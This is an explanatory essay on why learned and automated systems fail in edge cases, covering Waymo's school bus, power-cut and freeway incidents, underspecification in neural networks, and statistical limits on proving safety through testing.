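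Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer, counts two failed fixes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, although schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

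### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of streets. The cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Dead traffic lights were not a missing case. In Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company explains that its cars treat them as four-way stops and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed. If requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute and the staff can answer $\mu$, then whenever $\lambda$ is larger the backlog after $t$ minutes is

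$$(\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

If the staff can answer 30 requests for help a minute, they will easily handle 10, but at 50 a minute, 200 requests will be unanswered after ten minutes. The procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, and Waymo had not adjusted it as the fleet grew. The designers had not accounted for how many cars would need help at once.

The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and stresses the risk when cars lose contact with remote staff. More staff would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help a car with no connection. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some taxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

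Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. Only another large power cut will properly test these changes.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had the same trouble with roadworks as with school buses. In spring 2026 several of its taxis drove into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA warned that the software could drive a taxi into such a zone and keep going at speed. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, then returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

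On 5 November three Waymo taxis entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found that the November incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

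### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

When critics raise these failures, Waymo points to its overall record. In December 2025 it claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and a twelvefold reduction in those involving pedestrians. Potter reports more recent figures of a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in injury crashes.

Waymo produced these comparisons itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose to compare with. A fair benchmark has to match the roads, the weather and the time of day, and allow for minor crashes that people never report. The average human record includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a driverless car could beat it without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. Fatal crashes are so rare that a reliable comparison of fatal crash rates takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

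An independent analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The analysis did not compare Waymo with human drivers. Still, the choice of benchmark alone would be unlikely to produce a reduction of around 80% in injury crashes relative to human drivers, so the cars probably do have fewer of them on the roads they use.

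As in face analysis, a good average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in a particular situation, such as a closed lane. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has 10 injury crashes in that situation and 8 everywhere else. Its total of 18 is 82% lower than the human total, but it has ten times as many crashes in that situation.

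Many of Waymo's failures don't count toward its average crash rate because they involve no collision. The company reported no collisions in the school bus incidents covered by its recall or during the November closure on Route 101. A taxi that blocks a street during a power cut doesn't count either, even if an ambulance is stuck behind it.

Whether a driverless car appears to do better than a human driver can depend on where the comparison starts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo said the taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model is right, the taxi's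 impact had over 80% less energy than the human driver's would have had. But the comparison starts when the child came into view and puts the human driver in the same position as the taxi. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars might already have been going slower than 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are supposed to behave near schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.

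Waymo also claims that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers do badly. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the taxi, and Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations by Waymo's cars in about half a school year. At that pace they would commit about 48 in a full year, or roughly 0.5% of the human total. Waymo's record is therefore better only if its cars make up more than 0.5% of the traffic that meets stopped buses in Austin. Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week across the country, but that figure doesn't give their share of the traffic in Austin.

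## What do these failures have in common?

People often cite these cases together, although some of the systems learned from examples and others followed instructions that engineers had written.

| Case | Learned system? | What the data or design covered | What was left out | Kind of imbalance | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face classifiers in *Gender Shades* | Yes | Undisclosed, probably mostly lighter-skinned faces | Probably enough darker-skinned women | Probably under-represented | Perhaps camera exposure and the vendors' cut-off |
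| Face recognition in NIST's tests | Yes | Undisclosed, perhaps mostly faces from the developer's region | Perhaps enough faces from other regions | Probably under-represented | One threshold for everybody |
| Air Force target recogniser | Yes | One missile at an oblique angle | Several missiles from overhead | Missing | A different sensor |
| Patriot and the Tornado | No | Anti-radiation missiles from around the world | A way to tell a descending friendly jet from a missile | None (no training data) | Failed radio identification, poor links, trusting crews |
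| Aegis and Iran Air 655 | No evidence of it | War on the open ocean | A direct display of whether an aircraft was climbing | None known | Perhaps a changed track number; stress |
| DeepDream | Yes | 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds | Nothing that explains the dogs | Over-represented | A loop that altered the picture |
| PULSE and the Obama photograph | Yes | Probably mostly white faces | Enough Black faces | Under-represented | The search method, detail lost in the blur |
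| Uber crash in Tempe | Partly | Pedestrians at crossings | Pedestrians crossing elsewhere | Unknown | Discarded positions, delayed braking, an inattentive operator |
| Waymo and school buses | Partly | Stopping for buses, not blocking them | A bus the taxi seemed to be blocking | None known | A remote worker's wrong answer |
| Waymo in the power cut | Partly | Dead traffic lights | Many cars asking for help at once | None known | Perhaps lost phone connections |

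Only the Air Force recogniser seems to have failed simply because its training data left out a situation, and even there the sensor changed along with the view. In the Patriot, Uber and Waymo cases, the best-documented faults were in rules and procedures that engineers wrote, which more training examples would not have corrected. The mechanisms below mainly explain failures in learned systems, although weak tests affect hand-written software too.

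### Common situations count for more

Training minimises average error, so a situation's influence depends on how often it appears in the data. For example, in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to decide whether a person was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training photographs and blond men only 0.85%. The networks were right 94.7% of the time on average, but they failed to identify 62.7% of the blond men as blond, compared with 19.1% of the blond women.

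A rule that labelled every man "not blond" would be wrong about every blond man, yet it would lower accuracy by only 0.85 percentage points on data with the same mix. Reporting errors by sex would not have exposed the problem either. The error rate was lower for men (2.4%) than for women (7.2%) because most of the men were not blond and the networks nearly always labelled those men correctly.

The same mechanism probably contributed to the errors that *Gender Shades* reported on darker-skinned women. Conversely, it gave dogs a large influence on DeepDream's network because the training data contained many dog photographs.

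### Several rules can fit the same examples

Even plentiful examples can leave a question open. In the 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor imagines a classifier that learns to recognise cats from photographs of only house cats and dogs. Most people know that wild cats are cats too, but the classifier may have no way to infer this from its training data.

Suppose that rule $f$ counts every member of the cat family as a cat, while rule $g$ counts only small ones. If $S$ is the set of training photographs, then

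$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but} \quad f(\text{lion}) \neq g(\text{lion})$$

Both rules have a perfect score, and a million more photographs of house cats and dogs would not distinguish between them, but a few labelled photographs of lions would. The right label for a lion depends on what the classifier is for. A zoo would want it to count a lion as a cat, but the owner of an automatic cat flap would not. The developers know which label they want, but their examples don't show it.

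D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different functions that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers get one of these functions more or less arbitrarily, and which one can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the parameters.

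To test this, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger model that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. These copies differed only in the random choices of their final training on ImageNet. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

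| Test images | Standard model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet: familiar objects in varied settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of the standard model were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

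The ObjectNet result is less dramatic. The standard model's accuracy varied by only 0.2 points, although this was more than chance would easily explain. On average, two copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that disagreement is to be expected, because both copies were usually wrong on ObjectNet and could be wrong in many different ways.

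D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a program that classifies skin conditions. The copies' accuracy on one of the darker skin types, Fitzpatrick Type IV, varied more than expected by chance, with a p-value of 0.03. This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested four skin types, and if the tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value that low about one time in nine by chance.

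Later work has mostly supported the general finding, but the size of the effect varies a lot. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and separated real differences between them from luck with a particular test set. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set that differs substantially from the training data. The networks differed more on unfamiliar images, but the differences in average accuracy were still small.

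Performance on unfamiliar data can vary widely between training runs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. Runs of the same type of network started from identical parameters and differed only in how the training examples were grouped and ordered. In the two setups that coped best with unfamiliar images, most runs did well on all three test sets, but one of the five runs in one setup and two in the other did substantially worse on all three.

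Language models have the same problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. They trained 25 for each task and model size, and the accuracy of each set of 25 on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet on two of the three tasks, a pair of reward models that had started from different random seeds usually picked different winners from the same 16 answers. Some of these choices may have been between equally good answers. But reward models with a different starting seed also gave the winning answers noticeably lower scores, so the disagreement went beyond ties. (D'Amour is a co-author of this paper as well, while Jordan worked separately.)

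Training data can also favour the wrong rule, so underspecification does not explain every failure. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks did help predict cancer in the training data, so a new random seed would probably not have removed the problem. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) reproduces the effect with coloured digits. Ordinary training worked well when shape predicted the label better than colour did, but when colour was the better predictor, it produced classifiers that failed once the link between colour and label was reversed.

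*Gender Shades* found that products from three companies all did worst on darker-skinned women, so the errors probably didn't come from an unlucky random seed either. A shared cause is more likely, whether in the photographs, the training data or the task.

### Tests can share the gaps

D'Amour and colleagues found a clear example of a test with the same gap as the training data. They trained ten copies of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using images from several types of camera, then tried them on a type that was absent from the training data. Two copies that they examined closely gave probabilities that matched the real rate of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras, but the two behaved quite differently on the new one. A clinic that tested them only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

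PULSE's mostly white test photographs left a similar gap, as did the predictable threats in Aegis's sea trials.

### A classifier has to choose one of its labels

Like the imagined aircraft classifier, a program that knows only "cat" and "dog" must give one of those answers for a toaster. It may be as confident as it would be about a real cat, because only the differences between its scores count. Suppose a clear photograph of a house cat gets a score of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", while the toaster gets −6 and −9. Both gaps are 3, so in each case

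$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 1} \approx 95\%$$

The toaster's scores are much lower, but the program discards that information when it converts them into percentages. The Air Force recogniser was similarly overconfident, although nobody has published how it calculated its confidence.

Taylor gives a well-known example in which a classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after researchers made a tiny change to the image. This shows that a classifier can be highly confident in an obvious mistake. How often such errors happen naturally is a separate question, because the researchers designed the change to cause an error.

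Adding an "other" label is not enough if the rest of the system handles it badly. Uber's software had one and applied it several times to the woman in Tempe, but then usually predicted that she would stand still.

### Data or design?

Researchers disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how much the data is to blame. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on the dispute, describes cycles of misunderstanding in which people use words such as "algorithm" and "bias" in different senses.

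The best evidence that the data cause these failures comes from comparisons in which the data change and the program stays much the same. DeepDream's dogs disappeared when the network was trained on photographs of places. Several Chinese face recognition programs did well on East Asian faces, which supports the same conclusion less directly. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes programs that matched dermatologists at telling harmless moles from cancerous ones but did worse on skin of colour, and attributes this to training sets of mostly fair-skinned patients. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that face analysis improved on darker faces after companies provided better data, though the companies may have changed other things at the same time.

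In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues that a model's design, as well as its data, affects how much harm it does, and that changing the design can be less burdensome than collecting comprehensive data. Developers can rebalance their data only if they know which features matter and have labels for them.

Her earlier experiment on blond hair is some of the best evidence for this view. Hooker and colleagues removed 95% of the networks' parameters, a technique called pruning that developers use to fit models onto phones and other small devices. Average accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%. Before pruning, the error rates for younger and older men were nearly equal, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Pruning raised the rate for younger men by 8% and the rate for older men by 49%, to about 3.7%. The photographs and labels were the same, so the wider gap came from the choice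 to prune.

Their explanation for the pattern is less convincing, because pruning did not simply shift errors towards the rarest group. They emphasise that pruning raised the false positive rate by 50% for men, compared with 6% for women, and link this to the rarity of blond men in the training data. But these false positives are men who are not blond, and such men are common in the data. Among people who were blond, pruning raised the share the networks missed by 40% for women and only 8% for men.

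Other design choices can have similar effects. Google's PAIR research group warns that differential privacy, a training method that limits what anyone can extract about a single example, can reduce accuracy for under-represented subgroups. A likely reason is that a group with few examples depends more on each one. FinRegLab's summary of Hooker's article names the length of training as another such choice. The Face++ cut-off also affected how errors were divided between men and women, whatever the training data contained.

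Biased data can even produce a bias in the opposite direction. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows how, using an economic model. Suppose a lender holds one group to a higher standard and relies partly on impressions that it never records. The members of that group who get loans will be unusually reliable, so a program that learns from their repayments may rate the whole group too favourably. The result is theoretical and depends on several conditions, but it refutes the claim that a program *must* inherit the bias in its data.

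The evidence supports both sides, since changing either the data or the design can change whom the errors affect. Which matters more depends on the kind of gap. If a group is under-represented, developers can give its examples more weight or choose a model that handles them better. When a situation is missing altogether, they have no examples to reweight, so they have to collect some or add a safeguard that doesn't depend on them. Developers also decide what data to collect, so tracing an error to the data doesn't excuse them.

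### Is learned perception inherently brittle?

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than gaps in data. In her account, a vision program works from the bottom up, detecting edges in an image and learning which arrangements of lines go with a label such as "tiger". People also reason from the top down, using expectations to fill in what they cannot see. A driver can infer the position of a lane marking under snow, or recognise a stop sign partly hidden by a branch. She calls a system brittle if it can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

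Engineers usually respond by collecting examples of the condition that caused trouble. Cummings doubts that this can succeed, because every new sensor or condition may need a large amount of new data. The retina program's behaviour on an unfamiliar camera and the Air Force recogniser's poor result with a different sensor support her concern. The standard ImageNet model was also brittle, as its accuracy fell from 76% to 20% on heavily pixelated photographs.

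But these failures don't establish her claim that machine learning *fundamentally* lacks the ability to reason from the top down. The larger model in the same experiment was right on 56% of the pixelated photographs, so brittleness is at least partly a matter of degree, though its copies still varied far more on unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. Many of the networks that learned to compare shapes could apply an abstract relation to unfamiliar images, which is also evidence against a strict limit, although comparing shapes is much simpler than understanding a street.

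Some of her examples have other explanations. She describes a driverless shuttle that was in a crash with a slowly reversing lorry, whose driver expected the shuttle to back away. The shuttle could not reverse, so understanding the driver's intention would not have been enough. She also counts the Uber crash as a failure of bottom-up processing, but Uber's software did use expectations about where objects would go, and they were wrong for a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. People make this kind of mistake too. One explanation for the American jets lost over Kuwait is that a pilot saw what he expected to see.

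## Why can developers not list the edge cases in advance?

Developers cannot prevent these failures by listing every situation the system might meet and collecting examples of each, because even an ordinary street presents too many combinations. The rarest dangers may never turn up in any feasible amount of testing. As Kroll and Berzins put it, practical data sets are finite, while a real physical environment usually has an unbounded set of possibilities. But this does not excuse leaving out common situations, and several of the best-known failures involved ones that any developer could easily have listed.

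### How quickly combinations add up

Suppose a developer describes street scenes with 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining and whether there is a cyclist. Each question doubles the number of possible scenes:

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

Testing every scene for one minute each would take two years without a break. Ten more questions would raise the number of scenes to just over a billion and the testing time to about 2,000 years.

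Many of these scenes are impossible, and many others call for the same driving, so a developer could cross most of them off. But it is hard to know which details are safe to ignore. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Every serious set of driving data probably includes people, poles and stop signs, but a list that recorded only whether a scene contained them would treat these two scenes as the same.

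A developer can shorten the list by grouping scenes into broad types, such as changing lanes or emergency braking. But Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that somebody can always think of another type, and that adding one new object, such as a kangaroo, may make a scene difficult. Broad types also hide differences like the one between the two stop signs.

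### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can't name the situations they have never seen, but they can estimate how often they will meet one. Gale and Sampson explain the flaw in using observed frequencies for this estimate. If a situation in 2% of the recordings gets a probability of 2%, one that is missing from them gets a probability of zero, although a world with many rare things will usually have quite a few that the sample missed.

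The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, defines the missing mass as the total probability of everything absent from the sample, which is also the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

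If a developer has recorded 10,000 scenes and 300 kinds of scene appear exactly once, an estimated 300 / 10,000, or 3%, of new scenes will be of kinds that the recordings lack, which is about 30 of the next 1,000.

We can learn about kinds of scenes never seen from those seen only once. If we set aside one of the 10,000 scenes, its kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if that kind appeared exactly once. Repeating this for every scene gives 300 that would have been new, or 3% of the total.

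The same result follows from the probabilities. If kind $x$ has probability $p_x$ and there are $n$ independent observations, the expected missing mass and the expected value of the estimate are

$$\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$$

These differ only by one observation, which hardly matters when $n$ is 10,000.

The estimate applies only to the mix of situations that the developer sampled, so recordings from a dry city give no estimate for a wet one. It also requires independent observations. If the 10,000 scenes are video frames taken a second apart, a strange vehicle will appear in dozens of frames, hardly any kinds will appear just once, and the estimate will be far too low. The result depends on how finely the developer sorts the scenes, too. Separating fixed stop signs from hand-held ones can turn one familiar kind into two, one of which may appear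 only once.

Even if developers correctly estimate that 3% of inputs will be of new kinds, they don't know how well the system will handle them. Roos, Grunwald and colleagues show that the error on cases absent from the training set may differ significantly from the measured error, even with large samples. For example, if a system errs on 2% of all inputs and 3% of inputs are of new kinds, its error rate on the new kinds could be anywhere from zero, if none of its errors fall there, to 67%, if all of them do.

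### What a clean test record proves

Another approach is to ignore the kinds of situation and just count failures. If every trial has the same chance $p$ of failure, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

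A delivery robot that brakes correctly in all of 300 trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure.

For the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a developer would need

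$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. And the safer the cars become, the longer it takes to measure how safe they are.

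Less serious events are much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for that comparison.

Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles autonomously when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance they calculated. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before releasing the cars to the public, and Waymo drove most of its miles while already running a taxi service.

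There were deaths during those miles too. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviewed Waymo's crash reports, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo taxi in Tempe in 2025 and died after another car hit the motorcycle. The taxi was apparently not at fault, but the death should still be counted because the human rate of 1.09 includes every death, whoever caused it. Leaving it out would bias the comparison in the taxis' favour.

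The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark. Waymo advises against using it because crash rates vary so much from place to place. If human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates had half the national death rate, the distance needed would double to 550 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to engineers on a safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND calculation dated. He notes that each software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience, as could changes on the roads. Waymo (2026) reports that the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, so it covered roughly 50 million in the following three months, or a little under 4 million a week. If each weekly update reset the count to zero, a week without a death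 would show only that the death rate was below about 77 per 100 million miles, some 70 times the human rate.

Some of the miles driven before a software update should still count, since most updates presumably leave most of the driving unchanged. Counting all of them would be too generous, because an update can also cause new failures. Waymo's trouble with school buses in autumn 2025, for example, came partly from a change in how the software predicted what other road users would do.

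### Why fixing failures may barely help

A developer who can't list the hazards in advance might still find them by driving and fix each failure as it appears. Whether this works depends on how the risk is spread across the hazards.

Imagine two cars. One has ten hazards, each of which causes a failure on 1 trip in 10,000. The other has ten thousand, each of which causes a failure on 1 trip in 10 million. Both cars fail on about 1 trip in 1,000:

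$$10 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Suppose two self-driving cars each fail on 1 trip in 1,000, one because of ten hazards and the other because of 10,000 equally likely ones. If engineers fix ten hazards in each car, the first stops failing, while the second still fails on 1 trip in 1,001. The second car has a long tail, a very large number of situations that are each rare but together occur often enough to matter.

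Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, gave a similar comparison that also allows for the difficulty of finding the hazards. He assumed a billion miles of testing, with one dangerous surprise every million miles:

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of the same kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
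| Share of kinds met during testing | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing everything found | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

With many kinds of surprise, a billion miles of driving and about a thousand perfect repairs would make the car 1% better.

A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell whether surprises come in 100 kinds or 100,000. Testing would produce about 1,000 surprises in either case. With 100 kinds, each would turn up about ten times, and hardly any would turn up only once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next surprise would be of a new kind is about 99%. A company whose failure reports keep describing the same few problems has reason to think that repairs will help.

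Driving plausibly resembles the right-hand column, but this has not been established. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), an announcement of his paper on the subject, says only that such a distribution could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. The failures that got Waymo into trouble, such as passing school buses and entering closed lanes, happened repeatedly, which looks more like the left-hand column. But news reports may distort this picture, because a failure that recurs near a school attracts more attention than many unrelated failures that each happen once.

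Repairs can also fail. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) apply to simulated driving what software testers call the "pesticide paradox", after the insects that survive a pesticide and go on to breed. Engineers who keep fixing a program until it passes a set of tests remove the bugs those tests can find, but the program may still fail in situations that differ only slightly from the tests. They need new tests to check the repair.

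Retraining a learned system can also be difficult. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one training process covers everything from the sensors to the driving. That can make it hard to work out which examples would change an unwanted behavior. He says the question is still unsettled.

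### When could a developer stop looking?

Hauer and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when a list of situations is complete enough. Developers sort their recorded driving into types and work out how common each type is. They then add a hypothetical unseen type, with an assumed probability, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared at least once. The simulation shows how many recordings are needed to catch every type 95% of the time. If the developers already have more recordings than that and have found nothing new, they can stop.

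In one example, finding an imaginary type with a probability of 1 in 1,000 took 2,991 recordings, almost exactly what the rule of three gives. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, it took about 30,000. The number was much higher when the list already contained very rare types. In an example with 30 types of city driving, some as rare as 1 in 10,000, even finding a new type with a probability of 1 in 1,000 took about 46,000 recordings, because the simulation had to run until all the other types had appeared too.

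The rule is useful when the list of types is short and stable. When there is a long tail of rare types, new ones keep turning up and the developers never get to stop, unless they file each strange scene under a familiar type, which is easy to do by accident. In one of the data sets that Hauer and colleagues used, researchers had written six types by hand and assigned all the driving to them, so nobody could discover a seventh.

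### Koopman's account of the long tail

The figures above do not weight hazards by severity. Koopman uses the American Powerball lottery to show why frequency is a poor guide to importance. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a data set of a million tickets has only about a 0.3% chance of containing a winner, yet the grand prize is the main reason people buy tickets. He describes a severe crash as the reverse of a lottery win, the event that matters most but is too rare per mile to appear in much of the data.

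Much of what he includes in the tail is ordinary. Examples from his own experience include families walking to worship on Friday evenings, students running across a busy road from their bus just before class, and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. Local drivers expect all of these events, but the events depend on the place and the date, so a list that works in one city in July may have gaps in another city in September.

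Human drivers don't have a complete list either. Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. Something about the scene bothered him, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. Driving between the dog and the person would have caught the leash. He didn't need to have met this situation before, because he could notice that something was odd and give himself time to work it out.

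For this reason he asks only whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks robotaxis are easily a decade away from that, if they can get there at all. This forecast is a personal judgement, and Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is some evidence against it. That evidence isn't conclusive, because average crash rates reveal little about the rarest and most serious events.

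### Gaps that anyone could have foreseen

The long tail does not explain most of the famous edge cases well, because they involved common or predictable situations. It better explains why a car fails to understand a dog on an invisible leash. Dark skin is common, airliners fly on published schedules, and people cross roads between junctions every day. Koopman made the last point, "Pedestrian in road is expected," when listing the wrong lessons to draw from the Uber crash in Tempe.

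A large data set is very unlikely to lack a common situation by chance. If a situation makes up 1% of use, the chance that random observations all miss it is about 5% for 300 observations and about 0.004% for 1,000. So if damp roads make up 19% of driving but appear in none of 100,000 recordings, the developers collected the recordings in the wrong place or at the wrong time, or somebody later removed the recordings of damp roads.

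The million combinations are also a weak excuse, because most of these failures involved only one or two conditions. A person crossing away from a junction is one condition. *Gender Shades* found its highest error rates by combining two, skin type and sex. Waymo's software failed when a school bus had stopped and the taxi appeared to be in the bus's way. Twenty yes-or-no questions produce over a million complete scenes but only 190 pairs of questions. Each pair can be answered in four ways, which makes 760 combinations, and a small team could read them all in a day or two.

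Reading the list would not have guaranteed the right response, of course, and hindsight makes this look easier than it was. After an accident, the two conditions that mattered stand out from the other 189 pairs. A fair test of whether developers could have foreseen a gap has to rely on what they knew, or could easily have found out, beforehand:

| Kind of gap | Example | What developers could have known |
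|---|---|---|
| Known but left out | People crossing mid-road in Tempe | Uber's operators met them routinely |
| Easy to check but unchecked | PULSE's results on darker-skinned faces | Counting the faces in the test set would have revealed the imbalance |
| Foreseeable in general but not in detail | A kangaroo on the road | Unfamiliar animals and objects will appear sooner or later |
| Unforeseeable in practice | Electric scooters, for a car designed long before they reached cities | Perhaps only that new kinds of vehicle would appear |

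An edge case can be partly predictable. Any engineer could have predicted the backlog during San Francisco's power cut by multiplying the number of Waymo's cars by the requests each might make, even though nobody could have predicted the date of the power cut. Koopman argues that companies should plan for hurricanes and earthquakes in the same way, before they experience one.

At least among the failures that became public, more came from foreseeable gaps in the training data than the term "edge case" suggests. Koopman complains that companies use the term to deflect attention from embarrassing news, as though a situation were harmless because it was unusual.

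### Who decides what goes into the data

Gaps remain in training data, which suggests that they are hard to foresee. Kroll and Berzins point out that somebody has to choose what information to gather, which sensors to use and how to define the categories. Each of these choices affects which situations the system learns about, even though it may look technical.

The situations developers collect depend partly on how easy they are to record. Photographs of celebrities are already on the internet, and a test car records ordinary traffic on every drive. Recording icy roads requires a trip at the right time of year, and construction zones are slow and risky to drive through. Koopman notes that testing on public roads is good for finding the easy cases but is expensive and potentially dangerous. Closed tracks and simulations are safer, but developers can use them to test only situations that somebody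 has thought of.

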